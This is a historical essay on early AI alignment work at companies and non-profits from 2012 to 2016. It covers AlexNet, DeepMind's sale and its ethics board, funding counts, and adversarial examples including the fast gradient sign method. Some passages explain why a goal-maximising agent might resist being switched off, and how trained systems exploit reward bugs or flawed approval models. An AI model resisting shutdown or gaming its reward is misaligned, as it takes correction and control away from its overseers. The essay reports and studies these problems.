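# AI alignment research inside companies, 2012 to 2016, and why long-term AI was little discussed

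## Companies, terms and events, 2012 to 2016

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers intend, including systems far more capable than any that exist. Between 2012 and 2016 the field was small, and most of the research was done at non-profit institutes and universities. In the same years, deep learning moved from a few university groups into some of the world's largest companies. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A network consists of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection until the network's answers fit the examples. Researchers at the companies that adopted deep learning seldom discussed long-term AI, meaning where AI development might lead over decades, including the possibility of machines as capable as humans or more so.

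### Terms

In 2012 hardly anyone used the term "alignment". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, used "Friendly AI", and others used "control problem". The verb "align" became more common from late 2014, when MIRI put it in the title of its research agenda. Around the same time, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was writing about machines whose goals fail to match human values.

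These phrases all described the same problem. Training produces a program that does what the training rewards, which can differ from what its makers wanted. For example, if a bug in a video game yields points faster than playing does, a program rewarded for points will tend to learn to exploit the bug. In a game, the designers notice the bug and fix it, but alignment researchers were thinking of machines so capable that people might not get the chance to fix anything afterwards.

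The wider label, "AI safety", had two meanings. Some people meant the long-term risk, including human extinction. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* follows this usage when it lists the mathematician I. J. Good among the field's forerunners. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" and how to keep it under control. Others meant accidents in the products of the day, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian or a household robot breaking things. Two researchers who agreed that AI safety mattered could therefore have different work in mind.

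Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most intellectual tasks a person can. Nothing built between 2012 and 2016 came near it. The best-known systems each did only one kind of task, such as labelling photographs or playing Go.

### AlexNet and the move into companies

The 2012 ImageNet challenge set off the companies' hiring. This yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs was from 2010 a leading benchmark, which is a fixed dataset or task with a score that researchers use to compare methods. In 2012 the organisers gave entrants 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, to train a program on. They then scored the program on new photographs whose labels they had kept back. Under the rules of ImageNet (2012), a program could offer up to five labels for each photograph, and it made an error only if none of them was right.

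Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their professor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered a deep neural network now called AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest. It won, with errors on 15.3% of the pictures against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry used extra training pictures, but a version trained only on the supplied ones had an error rate of 16.4% (ImageNet, 2012), so the extra pictures account for little of the gap.

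The runner-up's program described images using four methods that researchers had designed by hand, and used learning to sort the descriptions into categories, whereas AlexNet learned directly from the pixels. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network of eight layers with 60 million adjustable numbers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, and the last gives a probability for each of the 1,000 labels. They trained the network on batches of 128 pictures. For each batch, an algorithm called backpropagation calculated how a small change in each number would alter the error, and the training procedure then adjusted every number slightly to reduce the error. Training took about 90 passes through the pictures, which lasted five to six days on two video-game graphics cards. By the end, the first layer had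 learned to detect edges and patches of colour, which nobody had programmed it to do.

Much of this was old. Several groups had discovered backpropagation by the 1980s, but networks with many layers were hard to train, and many researchers concluded that the difficulty was fundamental. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers then believed that such a system needed careful design by people who understood the task. AlexNet was strong evidence that a general learning procedure could do better if it had enough labelled data and computing power, which the networks of the 1980s had lacked.

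The network's size had been limited by memory and by how much training time its makers would tolerate, and the paper predicted that researchers could improve the results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are the processors on graphics cards). Vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two, and by 2015 newer networks had cut the error rate by a further factor of three.

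Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu had plenty of data and computing power but lacked people who could train deep networks, because only a handful of university groups had kept working on them. The companies therefore paid to acquire these people. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, in 2012, with no other staff. According to Cade Metz's *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (2021), Baidu offered $12 million, but Hinton decided to hold an auction by email instead, and the sale took place in a hotel room at Lake Tahoe that December. Google won against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced the sale in March without a price, and The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025)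 gives the price as $44 million.

Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between the company and the university. The attractions included money and the chance to work at a larger scale. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton, "Would you like to run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's?"

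In December 2013, Facebook announced that LeCun, a professor at New York University, would head its new research centre (Braun 2014). It made the announcement at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main machine-learning conference of the period, where the people it hoped to recruit had gathered. LeCun kept his university post. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, the third of the best-known deep-learning professors, stayed in academia. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) cites an estimate by Quid, a data firm, that technology giants spent some $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010.

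### The company laboratories

Google had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started Google Brain in 2011 inside X, the company's division for speculative projects, to find out what modern machine learning could do for Google's products. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI systems, unlike laboratories that worked on better search or speech recognition. Legg had earlier won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the organisation that became MIRI. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

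DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The company combined this with deep neural networks and tested the result on games. According to Google DeepMind's own history, an early program called DQN learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the instruction to maximise the score.

AlphaGo, the program that made DeepMind famous, played Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The number of possible continuations is far too large for a computer to examine them all, so AlphaGo used two kinds of deep network to narrow the search. One kind selected plausible moves. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against versions of itself. The other kind estimated who would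 win from a given position. The program could then look ahead along a few promising lines of play and evaluate where each one led.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. DeepMind disclosed the match the following January. From 9 to 15 March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in Seoul and won by four games to one. DeepMind says people had considered this achievement a decade away.

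LeCun set up Facebook AI Research. Ng, a Stanford professor and a founder of Google Brain, joined Baidu Research in 2014 and was its best-known leader. Speech recognition was among its main subjects. Microsoft Research, which dated from 1991, was by far the oldest of these laboratories and covered all of computer science. Its researchers built the very deep image-recognition network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2015. OpenAI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed, started in December 2015. It was a non-profit, so not strictly a company, but it competed with the companies for the same researchers, and Sutskever left Google to direct its research.

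### The groups outside the companies

Most alignment research before 2016 came from people who did not build deep networks. The oldest of their organisations was MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to create a self-improving Friendly AI, but turned towards preventing harm after Yudkowsky came to think that such an AI could be dangerous. It remained small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It took the name MIRI in January 2013. According to Timelines Wiki, it announced that April that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research.

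The 2015 workshop paper *Corrigibility* illustrates that research. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI, with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, asked how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. An agent that maximises some goal has a reason to prevent this, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Rewarding it for being switched off only gives it a reason to cause the shutdown. They examined several proposals without running experiments or training a network, found faults in each, and left the problem open.

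Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. FHI studied several threats to human survival, including AI. Its staff included philosophers and mathematicians.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in March 2014. Its founders were the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded earlier AI safety work; Meia Chita-Tegmark; and Viktoriya Krakovna, who later joined DeepMind. FLI organised conferences and gave grants, but did little research of its own. A $10 million donation from Musk paid for its first round of grants in 2015.

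### Chronology

- October 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet challenge by almost eleven percentage points.
- January 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- March 2013: Google buys DNNresearch, and Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever join the company.
- December 2013: Facebook announces at NIPS that LeCun will head its AI research.
- 26 January 2014: Google announces that it has bought DeepMind.
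- March 2014: Tegmark, Tallinn and their colleagues found the Future of Life Institute.
- Summer 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people.
- January 2015: FLI holds a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico and releases an open letter on research priorities.
- 11 December 2015: OpenAI announces its existence.
- 9 to 15 March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol by four games to one.
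- June 2016: Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of FHI publish *Safely Interruptible Agents*, on agents that do not learn to resist interruption. On 21 June Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, most of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, release *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

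## How many people worked on alignment in companies, and what the count leaves out

At the end of 2016 DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI together had the equivalent of five or six full-time researchers on long-term AI safety. In 2014 the companies probably had none. Both figures are based on an estimate by Sebastian Farquhar, who tried to total all spending on the subject over three years. He wrote it for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and it also appeared on AI Impacts as a guest post, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

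### Farquhar's estimate

Farquhar counted organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk to human existence from superintelligent machines. He included a project if its staff described it as AI safety work, or if people in the field pointed him to it. Where an organisation also did other things, he estimated what share of its projects concerned safety and counted that share of its budget. He tried to record money in the year the work took place, which was often later than the year a donor promised it. For example, FLI awarded its first grants in 2015, but he assumed the grantees spent none of the money that year and 37% in 2016.

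His results, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

In 2014 almost all the money went to two organisations, MIRI and FHI. MIRI did technical research, and FHI worked mainly on strategy, meaning how the world should prepare for advanced AI. Total spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. By then companies did about a third of the technical research, but MIRI still had the largest group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million.

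These sums were small by the industry's standards. The $44 million that Google reportedly paid for Hinton's three-person company would have funded all the companies' safety research for 27 years at the 2016 rate.

The company figures are also the least reliable in the table. MIRI published its budget, but no company published what it spent on safety, so Farquhar talked to some of the researchers and to people outside the companies, then guessed how much of each researcher's time went into safety. He multiplied the total by $300,000 a year to roughly cover salary, overheads and computing. He called the results very rough, and DeepMind had not confirmed its figure.

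### From money to people

Anyone can run this calculation backwards. Dividing the companies' spending by $300,000 gives 2.3 person-years of research in 2015 and 5.3 in 2016.

Farquhar also gave a headcount for the end of 2016 in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time people as one. He put DeepMind at 3 to 4 FTEs and wrote that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs". That range could apply to each company or to the two combined, so the total for all three could be anywhere from 3.5 to 7. His 2016 spending figures make it much more likely that he meant each company. They were $1.00 million for DeepMind, $0.45 million for OpenAI and $0.15 million for Google Brain, which at $300,000 per person comes to about 3.3, 1.5 and 0.5 people.

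The headcount and the spending agree, but Farquhar calculated the spending from the headcount, so neither confirms the other. Their agreement suggests that the spending is overestimated, because most of DeepMind's safety researchers joined right at the end of 2016 but the figure includes close to a full year's cost for each. Farquhar based it loosely on one researcher who was already there and three new hires. If the new hires had worked for about a month by the end of December, DeepMind did little more than one person-year of safety research in 2016. In that case, the three companies together did about three person-years, at a cost closer to $1 million than $1.6 million.

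The 2015 figure has a similar flaw. It includes $0.15 million, or half a person-year, for OpenAI, which started only three weeks before the year ended. Eight or nine people would have had to work on safety full time to do that much work in three weeks. Without OpenAI, the 2015 total falls to $0.55 million, or 1.8 person-years.

Growth in spending also overstates growth in research. Several researchers moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI in these years. According to Farquhar, a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would count as roughly ten times as much spending in Farquhar's figures, while perhaps doing much the same work.

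Other errors probably made the count too low. Farquhar relied on people identifying themselves or their colleagues as working on AI safety, and he thought his data captured such people "moderately-well". Someone who worked on the problem privately, or who preferred not to be known for it, would not appear. He also listed no team at Facebook, Baidu or Microsoft. If raising the subject could hurt someone's career, his method will have missed an unknown number of people.

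A rival estimate from the same period covers the whole world. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, put the number of people working fully on AI safety at about 100, of whom only about a dozen had formal training in a relevant subject. (Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft is evidently a joke and should not go down as a company safety researcher.)

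A count of 100 people is hard to reconcile with Farquhar's funding figures. Without the companies' share, about $5 million remains for 2016, or a little over $50,000 for each of the 95 people outside the companies, including overheads. MIRI's budget came to $250,000 per research fellow. Either many of the 100 were students and volunteers, or there were fewer than 100 people. One reader of a later survey of the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), remembered 2015 and would have guessed at most 30 people that year.

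### The size of the field, and later counts

Almost 6,000 people attended NIPS, the field's main conference, in December 2016, according to *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016). That is more than a thousand attendees for each company safety researcher on Farquhar's count. Krakovna searched the programme for papers relevant to long-term safety and picked out six, two from the main conference and four from its workshops. Four of the six were about how a machine could learn what people want, and the other two were about how it could explore its surroundings without doing something irreversible. She did not claim that the list was complete, but she was pleased to find so many.

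Yampolskiy used a figure of about 10,000 scientists worldwide working on making machines more capable. On that basis, the companies had about one safety researcher for every 2,000 of these scientists.

Companies have far larger safety teams now. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021), 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta (formerly Facebook). The total of 90 is about 17 times Farquhar's figure for the end of 2016. The method was no more exact than his. The compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Readers thought several of the numbers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40.

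Parmy Olson reported a larger number in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column published in Mint. The companies would not give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (about 3.4%). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said this was too low but still gave no figures of their own.

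The 2025 survey counted 40 people at Anthropic, while Glass.ai counted 119. Hiring explains some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which included people who keep AI tools secure and people who try to stop those tools from damaging users' mental health. The 2025 survey was narrower but still included research on making networks harder to fool and on understanding their inner workings. Farquhar included such work only if the people doing it saw it as AI safety. Companies certainly employ many more safety researchers than they did in 2016, but some of the apparent growth comes from counting kinds of work that already existed then.

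### Adversarial examples

The clearest case of company research outside Farquhar's count is the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered very slightly so that a program gets them wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. Three of the seven researchers were at Google, including Sutskever, and a fourth, Rob Fergus, was at both New York University and Facebook.

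The researchers tested the seemingly safe assumption that a network which labels a picture correctly will also correctly label a nearly identical one. They took a picture, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a search procedure that minimised the size of the change, multiplied by a constant, plus the network's error measured against the wrong label. They adjusted the constant until the change was just large enough to switch the label.

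The method worked on every network and every picture they tried. They made AlexNet label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people could hardly see.

Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a person could scarcely read them, and a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the score to zero. The changes also worked on networks other than the one they were designed for, so the blind spots were not accidents of a single training run. A smaller network got 20% of the examples made to fool another network wrong, while random noise of greater size caused it no errors.

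A year later, three Google researchers, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because their parts behave so simply. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If someone changes every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every change moves the sum in the same direction. With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the sum rises by ε*mn*. For example, with 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum rises by 10.5, although no single input has changed noticeably. Random noise does little because its effects on the sum mostly cancel out.

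This suggested a much faster way to make adversarial examples, which they named the fast gradient sign method. The change to the picture is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, and *J* the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows how the error would respond to a small increase in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus one, and ε sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes the gradient in a single pass, as in training, but this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the error.

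Their best-known example used a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a Google image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a pattern that looks like coloured static, with ε set to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the pattern alone "nematode" (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence. The combined image still looks exactly like a panda to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

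Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to remedy this by generating new adversarial examples throughout training and giving them the same weight as the ordinary pictures. On handwritten digits, this cut the network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

The remedy also improved accuracy on ordinary digits, a kind of benefit that machine-learning researchers valued highly. The error rate of a network trained this way fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version averaged 0.782%, the best result anyone had reported on that form of the benchmark, though the margin was too small to be statistically meaningful.

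### Technical debt and network visualisation

Google engineers were also studying how machine-learning systems go wrong in daily use. At NIPS in December 2014, a group under D. Sculley presented a position paper on the cost of maintaining such systems. KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015) explained the paper's central idea, technical debt, which means that a hasty design saves time at first but takes more time to repair later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and eight other Google employees, developed the argument further.

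Some of the risks that Sculley and colleagues list resemble the concerns of alignment researchers. One is entanglement, where the parts of a system depend on one another so closely that a change to any input can alter everything else. Another is the hidden feedback loop. For instance, a program that chooses which articles people see affects what they click on, and it then learns from those clicks. The program can therefore drift away from what its makers wanted without anyone changing it. But Sculley and colleagues were trying to reduce the cost of maintenance.

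Network visualisation was closer to alignment in its aim. In *Inceptionism* (June 2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described a way to see what a network had learned about, for example, bananas. They started with an image of random noise and changed it step by step to make the network more confident that the image showed a banana. This worked badly by itself, but much better once they also required neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in photographs.

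They wanted to know whether a network had learned the right features, and sometimes it had not. When they used one network to generate images of dumbbells, the images included muscular arms. They suggested that its training images might never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. The network's score on ordinary photographs might never have revealed the mistake, since dumbbells in photographs so often appear with arms.

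The technique became famous for its pictures. When applied to a photograph of clouds, it filled the sky with birds and dog-faced fish. In July the three engineers released their code in *DeepDream* (2015), partly because so many people liked the pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown a limit of this kind of research. They collected the images that most activated a single unit in a network and found that these shared a theme, such as a particular pen stroke. But the images that most activated a random mixture of units shared a theme just as clearly, so a researcher who finds a "bird unit" cannot assume that the network represents birds there.

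### Whether such work counts as alignment

All three lines of work fit the wording of the usual definition, since they concern systems that fail to do what their designers intend. The case for counting them is strongest for adversarial examples and the dumbbell. In both, training rewarded correct labels on a set of photographs, and the network learned a way to produce those labels that nobody intended. Goodfellow and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, comparing networks with excellent test scores to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it, because the networks had not learned the true concepts that determine the right answer.

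The same failure could matter more in a capable system. Suppose engineers train one network to predict whether people would approve of an outcome, then build a second system to search for outcomes that the first rates highly. The second system would do to the first network roughly what the fast gradient sign method does to an image classifier. It might well find outcomes that the first network scores at 99% but that people would hate.

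Some people at the time did make the connection. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compiled a list of AI failures to argue that such failures would become more serious as systems became more general. Under 2013, the list includes recognition networks that detected nonexistent objects in images of noise. Later, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave the fast gradient sign method its own entry. The 2025 headcount includes robustness to adversarial examples in technical safety research, and by that standard the companies' figure for 2014 would not be zero.

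A classifier, however, only labels pictures and has no goals to get wrong. Even if a network labeled every panda correctly under every possible attack, we would learn nothing from it about how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. MIRI's researchers were trying to solve that design problem, and better image recognition does not obviously help with it.

Counting all work that reduces unintended behaviour as alignment research would make the definition too broad. It would include AlexNet, which made far fewer errors than its rivals and so more often gave the label people intended, and almost everything else at NIPS. The companies had commercial reasons to want accurate networks and cheap maintenance, and would presumably have paid for this research even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence. Even people who did worry about it distinguished near-term from long-term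 safety. Krakovna put the 2016 NIPS workshop on interpretable machine learning under near-term safety, and limited her list of papers to long-term safety.

Counting work by its purpose is better for explaining why companies' researchers said so little about long-term AI. Goodfellow and Szegedy could publish on adversarial examples at leading conferences without mentioning the long term, so their papers are no evidence that the subject was open for discussion. The wider definition is better for measuring how much the companies produced that alignment researchers could later use, and by that measure Farquhar's count of zero for 2014 is misleading.

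Chris Olah's work shows how hard it could be to decide what to count as alignment research. In 2015, as an intern at Google, he helped make the dumbbell images. By the end of 2016, part of his time was included in Farquhar's count of half a person at Google Brain. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released tools for looking inside networks, which they had built on the DeepDream work.

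The wider definition would add few people. Nineteen company employees are named on the two papers on adversarial examples, the 2015 paper on technical debt and the post on visualisation. If each spent three months on the work, which is only a guess, it took less than five person-years between 2013 and 2015. Including similar papers would raise the total, but even ten times as much research would have occupied only about 16 people full time over those three years.

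## DeepMind and Google Brain: terms of sale, oversight board and first safety staff

### What DeepMind's founders believed

Farquhar's count of zero for 2014 includes DeepMind, although its founders thought that AGI could be extremely dangerous. Two of them, Hassabis and Legg, met at University College London, where both had research posts in the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he turned to neuroscience. Legg, a theorist, had worked as a doctoral student with Marcus Hutter on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI weights every program that could account for its observations, giving shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but the theory gave Legg an exact way to discuss machines more intelligent than people. He finished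 his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008.

In 2011 Legg answered questions that an interviewer was emailing to AI experts. Assuming no war or other disaster, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The interviewer also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. The question covered only badly made AI, so this range is not his estimate of the overall danger. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

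Legg was less sure what anyone should do. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before they tried to build AGI, he described a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought a few theoretical questions were worth studying, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. He wanted much more spending on the risks, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural. In his view, serious study of AGI risk would remain fringe until people began to expect human-level AI in their lifetimes. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

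The founders' interest in the dangers of AI helped them find backers. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind. About two years later, Hassabis had lunch with Musk, who said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

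Hassabis also hoped to reduce the danger by gathering the best AI researchers in a single team, perhaps in seclusion like the physicists of the Manhattan Project, so that they could build superintelligence carefully with nobody to race against, according to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). If safety depended on having the right people in charge when superintelligence was built, DeepMind's ownership mattered a great deal. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book is probably a better guide to Hassabis's thinking than to Google's.

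### The sale of January 2014

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Staying independent was hard to finance. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more, partly because of the price and partly because he thought DeepMind had become too mainstream. That December DeepMind dropped out early from the auction of Hinton's company. Hassabis disliked fund-raising, and he concluded that he could not compete for researchers with companies like the other bidders and would have to sell.

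According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a sale. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for the board.

Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, would not agree to the conditions. Mallaby instead writes that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, 2017) that the founders chose Google partly because it promised a neutral board, though he had not been privy to the negotiations.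 Google could also supply far more computing power than DeepMind could afford. Musk, too, tried to buy the company in early 2014 but failed. The conditions were therefore probably one of several reasons for choosing Google, but the founders did accept less money for a deal that included them.

Reports of the price Google paid for DeepMind differ. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put it at more than $500 million. Later that year, the technology site 9to5Google put it at more than $600 million. Metz and colleagues report that Google offered $650 million, and The Guardian cites a reported £400 million, about $660 million at the exchange rate of the time. The two lowest figures are minimums, so they are consistent with the higher ones.

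Google's side of the agreement is harder to establish. Efrati, who broke the news of the board on the day of the sale, had heard from two people familiar with the deal that the board was meant to ensure nobody abused the technology. Tallinn expected it to oversee and advise DeepMind. Android Authority later wrote that Google had to form an internal ethics committee, and by 2016 Hassabis was also calling it an internal board. The founders had asked for independent oversight, but a company normally decides which outsiders to invite onto an internal committee and whether to take their advice.

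In 2019, the journalist Hal Hodson reported a much stronger version of the agreement in a profile of DeepMind for 1843, a magazine from The Economist. According to 9to5Google's summary of the profile, DeepMind and Google had an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that put any AGI DeepMind created under the ethics board's control. Futurism, which also summarised the profile, wrote that the technology could therefore stay with Hassabis and his team instead of becoming another Google product.

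The founders would still have had trouble enforcing the terms. The weapons condition was easier to enforce, because a military project would be hard to hide from the company's engineers, who could refuse to work on it or resign. The oversight condition relied on a board that did not exist at the time of the sale, and it concerned a technology that nobody had built. The two sides could easily have disagreed later about whether a system counted as AGI. Google owned all of DeepMind and controlled its budget and computers. The founders' best protection was probably the threat to leave and take their researchers with them, which did not depend on a contract.

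### The ethics board

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis, Musk, Larry Page of Google and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended. Musk no longer had a stake in DeepMind because Google had bought out its investors.

The board's members agreed on little. A month earlier, Musk and Page had argued late into the night at Musk's birthday party about whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, report that Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best one winning. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Page, then Google's chief executive, apparently did not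 share the worry that had led DeepMind's founders to demand the board.

Within four months, Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a direct competitor. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that he had invited them in good faith and that they had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to double-cross him. The board does not seem to have met again.

Hassabis sounded much more positive in public. In January 2016, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, a reporter from The Guardian asked whether he would release any information about the board. He answered that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". He said that for the time being it mostly served to educate its members, and that nothing worth announcing had happened. That spring, according to *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he described a board of philosophers,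 lawyers and businesspeople whose names DeepMind would probably disclose "shortly". A year after the AlphaGo announcement, DeepMind still refused to name any members or confirm that the board had officially met.

"Progressing very well" is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's account. Hassabis may have been looking for new members, which would fit both his promise of names and a DeepMind spokesperson's later comment that experts from outside AI needed a lot of time to get up to speed. Bostrom defended the delay to The Guardian, saying that a board for long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly. But by January 2016 two of the people at the board's only known meeting had helped to start a rival, and Hassabis did not mention this.

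DeepMind had more success with bodies that dealt with current products. It set up a separate panel to review its work with British hospitals and published the names of the members, who included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Suleyman said the members would be unpaid and free to criticise DeepMind publicly. Hassabis had also been working on an external board that several companies would share. That idea may have contributed to the Partnership on AI, which DeepMind started in 2016 with Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. The Partnership had done little by January 2017. Suleyman said it would complement DeepMind's internal board, not replace it.

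The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal status to gain more independence from Google. One idea was a structure that non-profit groups use. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), they reasoned that no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research.

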